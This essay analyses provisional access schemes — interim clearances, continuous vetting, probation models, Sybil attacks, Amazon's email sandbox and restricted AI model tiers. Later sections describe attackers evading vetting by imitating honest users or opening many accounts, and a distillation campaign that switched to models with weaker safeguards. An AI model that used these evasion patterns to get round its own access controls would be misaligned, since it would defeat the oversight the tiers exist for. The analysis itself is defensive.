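Ana Montes, by contrast, had agreed to help Cuban intelligence before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. The vetting missed this, and she worked there for 16 years before her arrest. Glenn Duffie Shriver had secretly taken $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers before he applied to the CIA, but this came out during the agency's vetting, before he had any access.

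Four famous cases can't show what proportion of spies start before or after getting a clearance. Even a complete list of convicted spies would leave out those never caught, and a spy already trained by a foreign service when hired might be better at avoiding arrest. But other evidence suggests that many problems develop on the job. At a 2018 Senate hearing transcribed by Vote Smart, Charles Phalen, who ran the government's main background investigation bureau, said that blackmail was less common in espionage than bad decisions over "financial or other entanglements". A person can get into debt, or grow to resent an employer, long after an adjudicator has approved them.

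The added risk of interim clearances comes from someone like Shriver, whose secret a full investigation can find but a quick check can't, and who does harm in the months between the two. Ames and Montes are poor arguments against interim clearances, because Ames would have passed the full investigation too and Montes did pass her vetting. Shortening the interim period or withholding the most sensitive information during it reduces the added risk, but neither protects against a trusted official who becomes disloyal after ten years.

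### Continuous vetting

The government used to address that problem by reinvestigating cleared people, typically every five years. If someone got into trouble at a random point in the cycle, the next investigation was on average two and a half years away. Contractors had to report adverse information about their employees, and still do, but employees can easily hide a debt or an out-of-state arrest from them.

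Under the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reforms, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records continue for as long as someone holds a clearance. A new arrest or serious debt can trigger an alert, which an official reviews. DCSA stopped accepting requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026 (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The Department of Energy now reinvestigates people only if it can't resolve an alert or something they reported about themselves.

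Jamison reports that DCSA has enrolled about 948,000 contractor employees in the system, while ClearanceJobs gives 984,000 from the same meeting. Either figure is about a quarter of the total, so DCSA monitors nearly four million people.

The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It classed 92 percent as low risk, 6 percent as medium and 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high. These figures measure workload more than success, because they don't show how many alerts were accurate, how many led the department to withdraw a clearance or how many concerned the same person. The 13-day average also leaves out any time between an event and the alert it triggered. Even so, the system is almost certainly faster than waiting for the next five-year check.

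Contractors complain that the reviews are too slow. LaToya Coleman of the defence firm MANTECH told the September meeting that unresolved alerts had stopped employees from moving to new positions or programmes. Some of these people were still working in trusted jobs. An open alert can therefore block a move while leaving existing access in place, which is reasonable for a late credit card payment but not for anything serious. DCSA says it has had trouble contacting some of the people flagged by alerts. Contractors want the agency to reach them through company security officers, who usually know where an employee is, and to publish how long cases should take. DCSA is collecting more data on alerts and how it resolves them.

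Some of the checks are not yet in place for everyone either. The FBI's Rap Back service tells an agency when someone whose fingerprints it holds gets into trouble with the law. In March DCSA described a three-phase rollout to contractors, starting with people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, then going back to June 2010 and finally covering everyone else. GAO also has concerns about the schedule for the computer system meant to support the new vetting. Even when Rap Back is in place, it can pass on only what reaches the FBI, so it could miss a case like the one in Payne's letter, where only the local police had a record of the arrest.

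Continuous vetting would probably have had a better chance of catching Ames than Montes. Ames was in debt when he started spying, which a credit check might have shown. His income from spying then made him harder to catch this way, because a spy who pays off his debts looks like a lower risk, and Ames paid cash for a $540,000 house. Montes spied out of conviction and took almost no money, so her bank and police records would have contained very little for an automated system to flag.

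## What does good behaviour on probation prove?

Suppose 1,000 people enter a programme on probation and 10 of them are malicious. The gatekeeper removes anyone whose conduct looks suspicious. This catches the 60 percent of attackers who are careless, along with the 2 percent of honest users who look suspicious by chance. About 970 honest people and four attackers get through, so the malicious share falls from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

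Attackers who imitate honest users do better. The gatekeeper removes them at the same 2 percent rate as everyone else, so nearly all 10 get through. Probation removes about 20 people in total, but the malicious share of those who remain is still 1 percent, so passing it is no evidence that a user is honest.

The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The odds that a survivor is malicious equal the odds before probation, multiplied by the attackers' survival rate and divided by the honest users' survival rate. Careless attackers survive 40 percent of the time and honest users 98 percent, so a clean record cuts the odds to about two fifths of what they were. Attackers who imitate honest users perfectly survive at the same rate as them, so a clean record doesn't change the odds. Attackers who avoid the clumsy mistakes that get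 honest people removed may survive more often than honest users do, in which case a clean record slightly raises the odds.

Most programmes presumably face both careless attackers and imitators. If the 10 attackers are split evenly between the two, about seven get through and the malicious share falls to 0.7 percent. A second, identical probation would reduce it to about 0.6 percent, but further rounds would never get it below about 0.5 percent. The attackers left by then would mostly be the careful imitators, who can probably do more with fuller access. The gatekeeper knows only about the people it caught, so it can't tell from its own records how many imitators it has promoted.

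### When waiting pays

Whether an attacker bothers to imitate honest users depends on the reward. An attacker who misuses provisional access at once gains *g* and loses the access. One who behaves well for *T* periods and then misuses the fuller access gains *G*, minus the total cost *C* of behaving well. The discount *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps for each period the attacker has to wait. Waiting pays when

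δ^T·G − C > g

Suppose the attacker could gain 1 now or 20 after six periods of probation, with a discount factor of 0.9 per period. The later gain is worth about 10.6 today, so the attacker does better by waiting unless the burden of good behaviour, *C*, exceeds about 9.6, nearly ten times the immediate gain. Few programmes impose a burden that large. Bug bounties pay people for good behaviour, so *C* may well be negative there.

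The discount reflects both the attacker's impatience and the chance that the gain will disappear while they wait, for example because a company patches the flaw or a rival releases an equally capable model to everyone. That chance helps the gatekeeper, but only with secrets and capabilities that go out of date.

Changing the numbers shows how long probation has to be before the attacker would rather strike at once:

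| Assumptions | Shortest probation that makes waiting unprofitable |
|---|---|
| As above, but good behaviour costs nothing | 29 periods |
| Good behaviour costs 0.5 per period | 11 periods |
| Good behaviour costs nothing and the later gain is 200 | 51 periods |
| Good behaviour costs nothing and the discount is 0.99 | 299 periods |
| Good behaviour costs nothing and the immediate gain is 5 | 14 periods |

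If a period is a week, 299 periods is nearly six years. A foreign intelligence service might discount future gains so little that it would wait that long, and some real attackers have waited for years. Time alone is therefore a poor deterrent against the most capable opponents. A modest burden in every period works much better, if the gatekeeper can find one that honest users will tolerate.

A longer probation also gives careless people more chances to slip and investigators time to find evidence elsewhere. The Defense Security Service needed that time to uncover most of its mistaken interim clearances. If nobody is investigating, the extra months mostly just delay a careful attacker.

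If probation is so long that waiting it out is not worthwhile, an attacker will attack during probation rather than give up. That is an improvement only if the lower tier limits the damage they can do.

### Raising the stakes slowly

The table assumes that access widens in a single jump. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) instead models a relationship in which the stakes rise gradually. Two partners, unsure of each other's motives, set the stakes together, and each decides separately whether to cooperate or betray. If the stakes start small enough, two trustworthy partners can build lasting cooperation however pessimistic they are at first.

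*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a version closer to provisional access. In each period, a principal, such as a manager, chooses a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an agent, such as a new employee, cooperates or betrays. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the level of trust. Betrayal ends the relationship, and the agent gains and the principal loses in proportion to that level. Only the agent knows how much they would gain from betrayal. Good agents would gain so little that they prefer to cooperate forever, while bad agents will eventually betray.

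A bad agent who expects the level to rise quickly will wait for it. Let *α* be the level now, *α′* the level next period, *x* the agent's gain from betrayal at full trust and *Δ* the benefit of one period's cooperation at full trust. The agent is indifferent between betraying now and betraying next period when

αx = αΔ + δα′x

In one numerical example, Hua and Watson set *Δ* to 1 and *δ* to about 0.905, and let the bad agents' gains range from about 11.5 to 30. Solving for *α′* shows that the most tempted agent starts to prefer waiting when the level rises by almost 7 percent per period, while the least tempted does so at less than 1 percent. A gatekeeper who wants all the bad agents to reveal themselves early must therefore widen access very slowly, but programmes with two or three tiers widen it in far larger steps.

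In the simpler waiting example, where users neither gain nor lose by behaving well, the limit on growth is about 11 percent per period. At that rate it takes 29 periods to get from 1 to 20, the same as with a single jump. But a gradual increase gives honest users more access along the way, and it also works on people who turn malicious halfway. With a single jump after 29 periods, someone who turns malicious after 25 has only four left to wait, so the later gain is already worth about 13 to them.

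A slow schedule is hard to stick to. In another of Hua and Watson's examples, all the bad agents betray in the first period, when the level of trust is low. The principal then knows that everyone left is good and wants to jump to full trust in the second period instead of the thirtieth. But bad agents who foresaw that jump would behave well in the first period, and the plan would fail. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* finds that the types of partner separate quickly in the most efficient equilibria, but not in the version where the partners can renegotiate. In practice, a company that fast-tracks customers with perfect records gives bad customers more reason to imitate good ones.

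The models also assume that the gatekeeper notices a betrayal at once and can adjust the level of access in small steps. A spy who copies documents may go unnoticed for years, and an AI model that can write a working exploit for a small program may also be able to write one for an important program. Where either assumption fails, starting small protects the gatekeeper less than it does in the models.

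Even in theory, the drawbacks of starting small can outweigh its benefits. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender could offer a receiver no, low, medium or high trust, and the receiver could return the trust or default. The payoffs gave a selfish receiver a reason to wait before defaulting. Receivers discounted each later round by half, so returning low trust and then defaulting on medium trust was worth 22 + 0.5 × 72, or 58 points over two rounds. Defaulting at once, and then getting no trust, was worth only 42 + 0.5 × 15, or 49.5 points.

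The researchers compared this game with one that offered only high trust or none, under four sets of conditions. The option of starting small raised the players' joint payoffs in only one set, where three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted and the sender gained relatively little from trust. In the others, most senders were willing to offer high trust straight away, and smaller steps either made no difference to joint payoffs or reduced them. But the most a sender could lose was limited: the lowest score in a round was −20 points, compared with 24 for offering no trust. A wrong decision about access to an exploit-writing model could do far more harm relative to the benefit, so caution is easier to justify there.

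### Coming back under a new name

These models assume that someone who betrays a partner can't return as a stranger, but on the internet people often can. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when a new identity is free.

In their model, a large population plays in random pairs each round. Two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but anyone can switch to a new one.

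If names were permanent, players could punish whoever cheated in the last round, and almost everyone would cooperate. If players can change names freely, a cheater can come back as a newcomer, and if the others treat newcomers well, the cheating goes unpunished. The players could all agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious player, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody.

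Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution is for newcomers to pay their dues. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway because they will be veterans soon. A cheater who returns under a new name has to lose at least as much in dues as they gained by cheating. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, veterans in a large population have to cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time, which lowers the average payoff by about 5 percent. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does significantly better in a large population where mistakes are rare but do happen. As long as players can freely change their names, honest newcomers have to accept some losses, because nobody can tell them from returning cheaters.

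Newcomers face worse terms in real markets too. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending goods, but shipped to established buyers immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first.

An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheater may exclude honest people who are poor. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have a trusted body issue each person only one identifier per community. A technique called a blind signature lets the body confirm that someone hasn't had one before without learning which identifier they will use. The community can then ban someone permanently without knowing their name. The passport checks that AI companies use offer less privacy.

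Dues work best against people who hope to cheat repeatedly for small gains. Someone planning one large theft incurs them only once, as part of *C*, and in the waiting example the dues would have to exceed 9.6 to deter the attacker. Friedman and Resnick also find that making newcomers play for low stakes is more wasteful than having them transfer something to veterans. This matters little for dangerous resources, where the main reason to start small is to limit the harm a malicious newcomer can do.

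### Many accounts at once

An attacker can also open several accounts at the start. If each careless account has a 40 percent chance of surviving probation, and the gatekeeper doesn't realise that the accounts belong to the same person, an attacker with five has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through. Probation can therefore look fairly strict for each account and still do little to stop the attacker.

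Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked whether the members of a computer network can detect such fake identities when there is no central authority to vouch for anyone. One option is to give every account a task that uses up most of an ordinary computer's resources, such as a hard puzzle. Douceur proved four limits on tests of this kind:

- An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members.
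- If accounts take the test at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of members by using the same computer for each test.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, a group of attackers large enough to supply the required vouchers can admit as many fake accounts as it likes.
- If members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even an attacker with very few resources may collect enough vouchers for several identities.

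Preventing all this would require members to have nearly equal resources and to be tested simultaneously across the whole network, which Douceur considers unrealistic for a large system. An AI company that checks passports is a central authority, so the proof doesn't show that its programme will fail. It does mean that limits per account are only as reliable as the identity check, which an attacker may be able to get around with a shell company or a willing friend.

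Waiting is an especially poor test of whether accounts belong to different people, because one person can wait out the same month with a hundred accounts. Wikipedia requires edits as well as time. According to its user access levels page, an account automatically gets "autoconfirmed" status once it is more than four days old and has made 10 edits, and "extended confirmed" status at 30 days and 500 edits. The higher threshold was mainly meant to enforce rulings that kept newer accounts out of certain disputed topics, according to Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed protection policy (2016).

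Both requirements are easy to game. A person can register an account and leave it alone until it is old enough. They can reach 500 edits by correcting typos or adding links, which at a minute each takes a little over eight hours. Administrators can take the status away if they notice someone has padded their count, but many honest newcomers also start by correcting typos.

In May 2025, Wikipedia's request for comment on the extended confirmed definition (2025) asked whether to raise the age requirement from 30 days to 90 and keep the edit requirement at 500. A longer wait would slow down someone who registers during an argument, or who has just lost an account and has no spare. It would do little against someone who prepares accounts in advance, since they would have three times as long to make the same edits. The edit requirement does more against that person, because ten accounts need 5,000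 edits but no longer a wait than one account. It becomes less effective if an AI agent can make the edits.

### What people do once probation ends

Some of the best evidence on how ordinary people change after probation comes from sick leave. In *Absenteeism and employment protection*, Ichino and Riphahn (2004) followed 858 people for 52 weeks each after a large Italian bank hired them between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will during the first 12 weeks. After that, under Italian law, a judge could make the bank take back a worker it had dismissed without good reason and pay the lost wages.

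The new employees were off sick for 0.68 percent of their working time during probation, or about one day every 29 weeks, and 1.50 percent afterwards, or about one day every 13 weeks. The gap barely changed when the researchers accounted for the month of hiring, the employees' characteristics, conditions at their branch and any gradual trend over time. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, report that the increase was strongest among men. They also argue that, because absence jumped suddenly, the change in protection explains it better than a gradual process, such as learning how much absence colleagues tolerate.

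The employees may have skipped work after probation, or they may have come in ill during it, which Ichino and Riphahn note can infect colleagues. Either way, a manager who judged them by their first 12 weeks would have expected less than half the absence that followed. But the averages don't show whether the people with the best attendance on probation also had the best attendance later. If they did, probation could still have helped the bank choose between them, even though it made employees look better overall.

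Riphahn and Thalmaier (1999), in *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods*, found a similar but less certain pattern in German survey data from 1984 to 1997. Among people who had been in a new job for five or six months at the end of the year, 29 percent had missed at least one day, compared with 43 percent of those with seven or eight months, just after a typical probation ends. Some increase is natural, because people who have worked longer have had more time to fall ill, but this increase was larger than the others. In the public sector the share rose from 29 to 75 percent, though the two groups had only 17 and 20 people. The public-sector share was back down to 40 percent among those with 11 or 12 months, which the researchers can't explain. Respondents also weren't asked whether they had been on probation.

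Behaviour may also change long after probation. Ichino and Riphahn compared German workers in 2001, at a time when public employees were almost impossible to dismiss once they were at least 40 and had served 15 years. After adjusting for differences such as age, health and type of job, they found that those with this protection missed about 5.8 percent of their working time, compared with 4.2 percent in the private sector. This is weaker evidence than the bank study because it compares different people, rather than the same people before and after a change in job protection.

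### What carries over to deliberate attackers

The bank employees probably didn't plan to take more sick leave after 12 weeks. They responded to a change in what their employer could do to them, while an attacker can plan for such a change from the start. So the studies support the idea that people behave better when they can easily lose their position, but we can't use the doubling of sick leave to estimate what share of attackers would wait for promotion.

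The new protection against dismissal probably caused the jump at the bank, and AI companies don't offer anything similar. They can still withdraw access after promotion, so an ordinary customer has a reason to keep following the rules. Losing access would matter much less to an attacker who needs the fuller access only once.

Good conduct is better evidence of honesty when an attacker would have to give up more than an honest person to behave that way. A hacker can get into GitHub's VIP programme with either one critical finding or seven low-severity ones, but the critical finding is much stronger evidence. An attacker could use or sell a critical flaw, and loses that chance once GitHub fixes it. Seven minor flaws are worth little to a criminal, so an attacker gives up little by reporting them to look trustworthy. Even a critical report doesn't rule out a patient attacker, who may expect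 to find something more valuable as a VIP.

A gatekeeper can also make early misuse look more rewarding than it is, for instance by leaving a fake password where someone on probation might find it. An attacker who believes the password is real expects a larger *g* and has more reason to misuse access early, while the harm stays small. This works only if attackers can't recognise the decoys, and the most patient attackers may leave even a real password alone.

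## Which provisional limits actually bound the harm?

A gatekeeper that can't tell a patient attacker from an honest user can still limit what either of them could do. To judge whether its limits are tight enough, it needs to estimate the loss bound. When harm adds up use by use, the calculation is short:

L ≤ n · min(Q, r·T) · h

*L* is the attacker's total damage and *n* is the number of identities the attacker holds. Each identity has a total quota of *Q* uses and can be used *r* times a day until the gatekeeper revokes its access after *T* days. The greatest harm one use can cause is *h*. The formula takes the smaller of *Q* and *r·T* because the attacker has to stop using an identity when its quota runs out or its access ends, whichever comes first.

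Suppose each identity has a quota of 500 and can make 200 uses a day, and the gatekeeper detects misuse after three days. That leaves time for 600 uses, but the quota stops the attacker at 500. If a use does at most $2 of harm, the loss can't exceed $1,000 per identity, or $50,000 for an attacker with 50 of them. Changing one or two of the limits gives these results:

| Limits | Uses before access ends | Greatest loss per identity |
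|---|---|---|
| As above | 500 | $1,000 |
| Detection after one day | 200 | $400 |
| Detection after 30 days | 500 | $1,000 |
| 50 uses a day | 150 | $300 |
| Quota of 100 | 100 | $200 |
| No quota, detection after 30 days | 6,000 | $12,000 |

A quota protects a gatekeeper that is slow to notice misuse, because it limits use even if nobody checks for a month. Faster detection helps only if it catches the misuse before the quota runs out, which takes two and a half days in the first row.

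Now suppose a single use can cause $10 million of harm. The formula then gives a limit of $5 billion per identity, which no gatekeeper could treat as safe. Even cutting the quota from 500 uses to one leaves a possible loss of $10 million. Revoking access within an hour may not help either, since an attacker making 200 uses a day gets through about eight in that time. The only useful option left is to reduce *h* by withholding whatever makes one use so harmful.

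The harm from one use, *h*, is also the hardest number to estimate. It has to include all the harm that follows from that use, and an attacker who gets one exploit from an AI model can run it against a thousand companies without using the model again. The estimate has to be the greatest harm one use could cause, not the average, because an attacker picks the most damaging request available.

### What each kind of limit does

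| Effect | Limits | What changes in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the loss | Withholding a capability, narrowing the scope, quotas, expiry dates | *h*, *Q*, *r* or *T* |
| Raises the attacker's cost | Identity checks, entry fees | Usually *n*, indirectly |
| Helps afterwards | Logs, data retention | Nothing, unless someone acts on them in time |

The rule that bars people with interim clearances from seeing nuclear weapons data lowers *h* even if the background check has missed something, because they never see the data. A quota also works without anyone judging the holder's character.

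Identity checks and fees deter attackers by making each identity more expensive. An attacker who wants money will keep adding identities as long as each one brings in more than it costs. If the attacker in the first example keeps half of the damage as profit, an identity is worth $500. A check that costs $600 to get around would make the attack unprofitable, but one that costs $20 would hardly matter. With $10 million at stake in a single use, neither check would deter the attacker, who would need only one identity.

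Logs usually help investigators find the culprit and work out what to repair. They can also limit the loss if an automated monitor checks them as they come in and closes the account, because that shortens *T*. Anthropic's data retention rule could serve either purpose, depending on how quickly the company acts on the data it keeps. Its cap of 75 users for Red Team Access limits how many people could misuse the model, but not how much harm each one could do.

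A limit belongs in the formula only if something enforces it. The Defense Department wasn't following its own six-month limit on interim clearances in 2017, so anyone who used six months as *T* would have badly underestimated the risk. Software enforces Anthropic's ban on long-lived keys but not its background checks.

A provisional limit holds if the system refuses requests that break it. If nothing stops the holder until a person notices the violation, the rule may still guide honest users, but an attacker is limited only by how long detection takes.

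### What revocation can't take back

People still know the secrets they have read after their clearance is revoked. In the formula, reading a secret counts as using it, so *h* has to cover everything the reader might later do with the information.

The owner of a secret can sometimes make it worthless after someone has learned it. A company can change a password that a former employee remembers, or patch a flaw before a bug hunter sells it. But it can't do the same for a customer's medical history, and a government can't change an informant's past. So a short period of provisional access is much safer when the owner can make the secret worthless afterwards.

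Model weights are particularly bad to hand out provisionally. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, a developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Anyone with a copy can run it as often as their computers allow, so the developer no longer controls the quota, the rate or the end date. The developer can keep control of these limits if outsiders use the weights on its own machines and can't copy them.

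### Amazon's email sandbox

Amazon's bulk email service, SES, is a good example of limits that fit the harm. A business might use it to send receipts or newsletters, but a criminal could use it to send thousands of fake tax notices. According to AWS's *Request production access (Moving out of the Amazon SES sandbox)*, every new account starts in a "sandbox", where it can send at most 200 messages in 24 hours and one per second, and only to addresses and domains the customer has verified or to a simulator.

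Spam does its damage message by message, so a cap on volume also caps the loss. Suppose one phishing email in 10,000 tricks someone out of $1,000, an average of ten cents per email. Even if a new account could write to strangers, 200 emails a day would do about $20 of damage. The average is a reasonable guide because a bulk sender can't tell which recipients will fall for the message.

A cap of 200 emails would hardly hinder an attacker whose one carefully researched email to a company's finance director could cost the company millions. The restriction on recipients does hinder that attacker, because the director's address won't be on the verified list. An honest developer loses fairly little, since the service's features work in the sandbox and the developer can test them on their own addresses.

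To leave the sandbox, a customer gives a website address, says whether the email is mostly marketing or transactional, and promises to email only people who have asked to receive it. AWS aims to respond within 24 hours and says it considers each request carefully. The sandbox is closer to interim access than to probation, because AWS doesn't ask for a record of good conduct there.

Wiz's *From Compromised Keys to Phishing Campaigns* describes how an attacker got through this review in May 2025. Wiz sells tools for detecting such attacks, but its account is detailed. The attacker had a stolen access key to another company's account and found that its email service was still in the sandbox. Within ten seconds, they sent requests in every AWS region to move it out. AWS treats the sandbox in each region separately, so Wiz suspects that one aim may have been to collect several quotas.

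AWS approved the request even though the justification was generic and the website belonged to a construction company with no connection to the victim. The limit rose from 200 emails a day to 50,000, and the attacker could now write to anyone. If each email did ten cents of damage, the possible damage would rise from $20 a day to $5,000. The attacker then sent phishing emails telling people at several organisations that their 2024 tax forms were ready, with a link to a site that Wiz believes was built to steal passwords.

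Before sending these emails, the attacker had opened a support ticket to try to get a higher limit, but the stolen key didn't have permission to do that. They then tried to give the key more permissions and failed again. The key's narrow permissions therefore capped the damage after the review had failed to. The sandbox had also limited the harm while the account was in it. A company copying Amazon's design would need to put as much care into the promotion decision as into the starting limits, because one careless approval raises the limit 250-fold.

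### Night driving and passengers

The best evidence that provisional limits reduce harm comes from teenage drivers. Under graduated licensing, new drivers practise with a supervisor, then drive alone with restrictions, usually on night driving and carrying passengers, and eventually get a full licence.

Passenger limits and night restrictions for young drivers both target unusually dangerous trips. *Young Drivers and Their Passengers*, a systematic review, found that the risk of a fatal crash was 1.24 to 1.89 times as high for young drivers with at least one passenger as for those driving alone, and 1.70 to 2.92 times as high for those with two or more. *Graduated Driver Licensing Intermediate License Nighttime Restrictions*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, notes that teenagers also have a higher risk of fatal crashes at night, when drowsiness may be a problem. NHTSA gives night restrictions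 five stars for effectiveness.

Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2022) conclude in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* that graduated licensing reduces crashes, although the size of the effect varies. Their review covered 34 studies and found a median fall of 15.5 percent in crash rates among 16-year-olds, according to Public Health Law Research's *Graduated driver licensing laws*. Stronger programmes seemed to prevent more deaths, but the reviewers wanted research on which restrictions are most effective.

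Other studies help a little with that question:

- Foss and Evenson, in *Effectiveness of graduated driver licensing in reducing motor vehicle crashes*, reviewed seven studies. New Zealand's whole programme reduced crash injuries among teenage drivers by 7 to 8 percent. Four studies of night restrictions or general curfews found substantially fewer crashes during the restricted hours, with injury rates 23 to 25 percent lower when the curfew began before midnight.
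- *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared American laws, using the crash rates of drivers aged 30 to 59 to allow for other influences. Laws rated good went with 30 percent fewer fatal crashes per head among 15- to 17-year-olds than laws rated poor, and laws rated fair with 11 percent fewer. Stronger night restrictions had larger effects, as did limits of zero or one teenage passenger compared with two or more.

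The American study also found lower death rates where teenagers had to wait longer for a permit or a licence. Some of the benefit of these laws therefore comes from refusing teenagers access to the road rather than limiting it. States with strict laws may also differ in other ways that the comparison with older drivers doesn't capture. But studies in different countries, using different methods, agree well enough to make it almost certain that the restrictions save lives.

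We shouldn't expect similar results against attackers. A teenager who can't drive at midnight doesn't cause a crash at noon instead, but an attacker who can't use one feature looks for another that will do the same damage. Most new drivers also don't want to crash, so a rule that many of them obey most of the time can reduce deaths even with patchy enforcement, whereas an attacker will break the rule whenever that is useful.

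Averages are also less informative about attacks than about accidents. A restriction that prevents a random 15 percent of crashes prevents about 15 percent of the harm, but if a limit on an AI model stops only the least skilled 15 percent of attackers, it may prevent almost no harm.

The driving results are more relevant to mistakes by honest users, which gatekeepers also have to worry about. A penetration tester who is new to a powerful model might aim it at the wrong company's server. Restricting newcomers to test networks, or to hours when a supervisor is at work, could prevent such mistakes for the same reason that night restrictions prevent crashes by new drivers. These rules would probably be worth having even if they never stopped an attacker.

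### When the review is late

A gatekeeper also needs a rule for reviews that take too long. American gun law has one of the riskiest such rules. A licensed dealer must check a buyer with the FBI, which usually answers "proceed" or "denied" but sometimes "delayed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms*, if the dealer has no final answer within three business days of a delay, the dealer may choose to hand over the gun. Some states require a longer wait.

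Dylann Roof bought a gun this way before he killed nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, in 2015. According to Roll Call, a news outlet that covers Congress, Roof had confessed to drug possession and should not have been able to buy the gun legally, but the FBI hadn't finished the check in time. The FBI missed the deadline 276,000 times in 2018, or in 3.35 percent of its checks.

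When the FBI finds out later that a buyer was ineligible, it asks the dealer whether the sale went ahead. If it did, the FBI notifies ATF, the federal firearms agency, which may have to get the gun back. The FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024) counts 116,587 denials in 2023, of which 3,139 potentially involved a gun that the buyer already had. ATF sent 2,128 retrieval cases to its field offices that year, including some from states that run their own checks. The report doesn't include the number of guns recovered.

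*Fast Facts* (2021), from the gun industry's trade association, NSSF, argues that the problem is small. It reports 2,898 retrieval referrals in 2019, or 0.01 percent of all background checks, and that about 79 percent of delayed sales in 2013–2015 got an answer within three business days.

The 0.01 percent figure is accurate but less useful, because most of the checks it counts finish on time and the deadline never affects them. Dividing the 2019 referrals by the 276,000 missed deadlines of 2018 gives about 1 percent. That figure is rough because it combines two different years. The rate among sales that went ahead would be higher, since some of those dealers presumably decided to wait. Giffords, a gun control group, cites the FBI as saying that buyers whose checks take more than three days are over four times as likely to be ineligible. This makes sense, because a record that needs more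 research often causes the delay.

The referrals also leave out buyers whose checks the FBI never finishes. The FBI deletes unfinished checks before 90 days. Roll Call's *FBI never completes hundreds of thousands of gun checks* (2019) cites the Justice Department inspector general's finding that 1.3 million checks were still unfinished at 88 days between fiscal 2003 and May 2013. Nobody knows how many of those buyers got a gun or how many were ineligible.

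In 2022 Congress gave the FBI more time to check some gun buyers under 21. According to the Justice Department, the dealer may have to wait up to 10 business days if the FBI needs to investigate further. The extra time will catch some ineligible buyers before the sale, but a buyer whose check takes longer than that can still get full access before it is finished.

The deadline prevents an agency from blocking a lawful purchase indefinitely by never finishing the check. But a dealer can't hand over a limited version of a gun, such as one that works only at a shooting range, so the law has to choose between full access and none while the answer is late.

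AI companies and security agencies have more choice about how to handle late reviews. At Anthropic, an applicant for Red Team Access stays on the defensive tier until the review is done, which prevents some useful work but doesn't give an unvetted applicant a model that will write exploits. This is the safest approach to late reviews among the programmes discussed here, provided that the defensive tier is acceptable for someone who may later fail the review.

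### Has anyone misused the restricted AI models?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) comes closest to showing whether these limits work for AI. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and fraud to attempts to copy its models. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Fable or the Mythos class, and it was one of illicit distillation, in which a developer covertly trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model.

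That is encouraging, but it could have several explanations. Even after June, only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, so there were few accounts to misuse. Fable was available to anyone, but it was released on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*), less than three months before the end of the nine months covered. A government directive also suspended access for part of that time.

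Fable also has strong safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable won't answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, and that Claude passes them to Opus 4.8 instead. An attacker who started with Fable might therefore have ended up using Opus. Anthropic doesn't explain how it would classify such a case.

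The report also covers only cases that Anthropic detected, from which it chose those it considered most notable and novel. A skilled attacker using a vetted company's account might look just like the company's own testers. The absence of Mythos cases could therefore mean that vetting kept attackers out, that they had little time or opportunity, or that nobody noticed them. Vetting probably explains part of the absence, because an attacker would need to get inside one of a small number of organisations, but the report can't show how much.

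The distillation cases are more informative because they describe what one attacker did when it met a limit. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, tried to collect Fable's answers to cybersecurity problems. Anthropic says its safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged that those models' safeguards were weaker.

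This is decent evidence for safeguards, though it comes from the company that built them. It isn't evidence for vetting, since Fable was open to the public. Unlike a new driver facing a night restriction, the attacker moved elsewhere, so the limit protected Fable's capabilities but didn't end the attempt to acquire cyber skills.

Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Vetting deserves more of the credit here, because distillation campaigns need huge numbers of exchanges. Alibaba's campaign used more than 151 million between May and July, and a small group of known organisations could hardly add that much traffic unnoticed.

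The same report also describes serious harm done with models that anyone can use. An operation that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI to target more than 20 organisations and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In one intrusion it took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The operation did not need Fable or Mythos. A lower tier caps the loss only if its own capabilities are fairly harmless, and by 2026 the public models' capabilities were not.

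### What is a limit worth when another model can do the same?

A limit on one model prevents only the harm that an attacker couldn't do with the next best alternative. If that alternative is nearly as good, even a perfectly enforced limit may achieve little.

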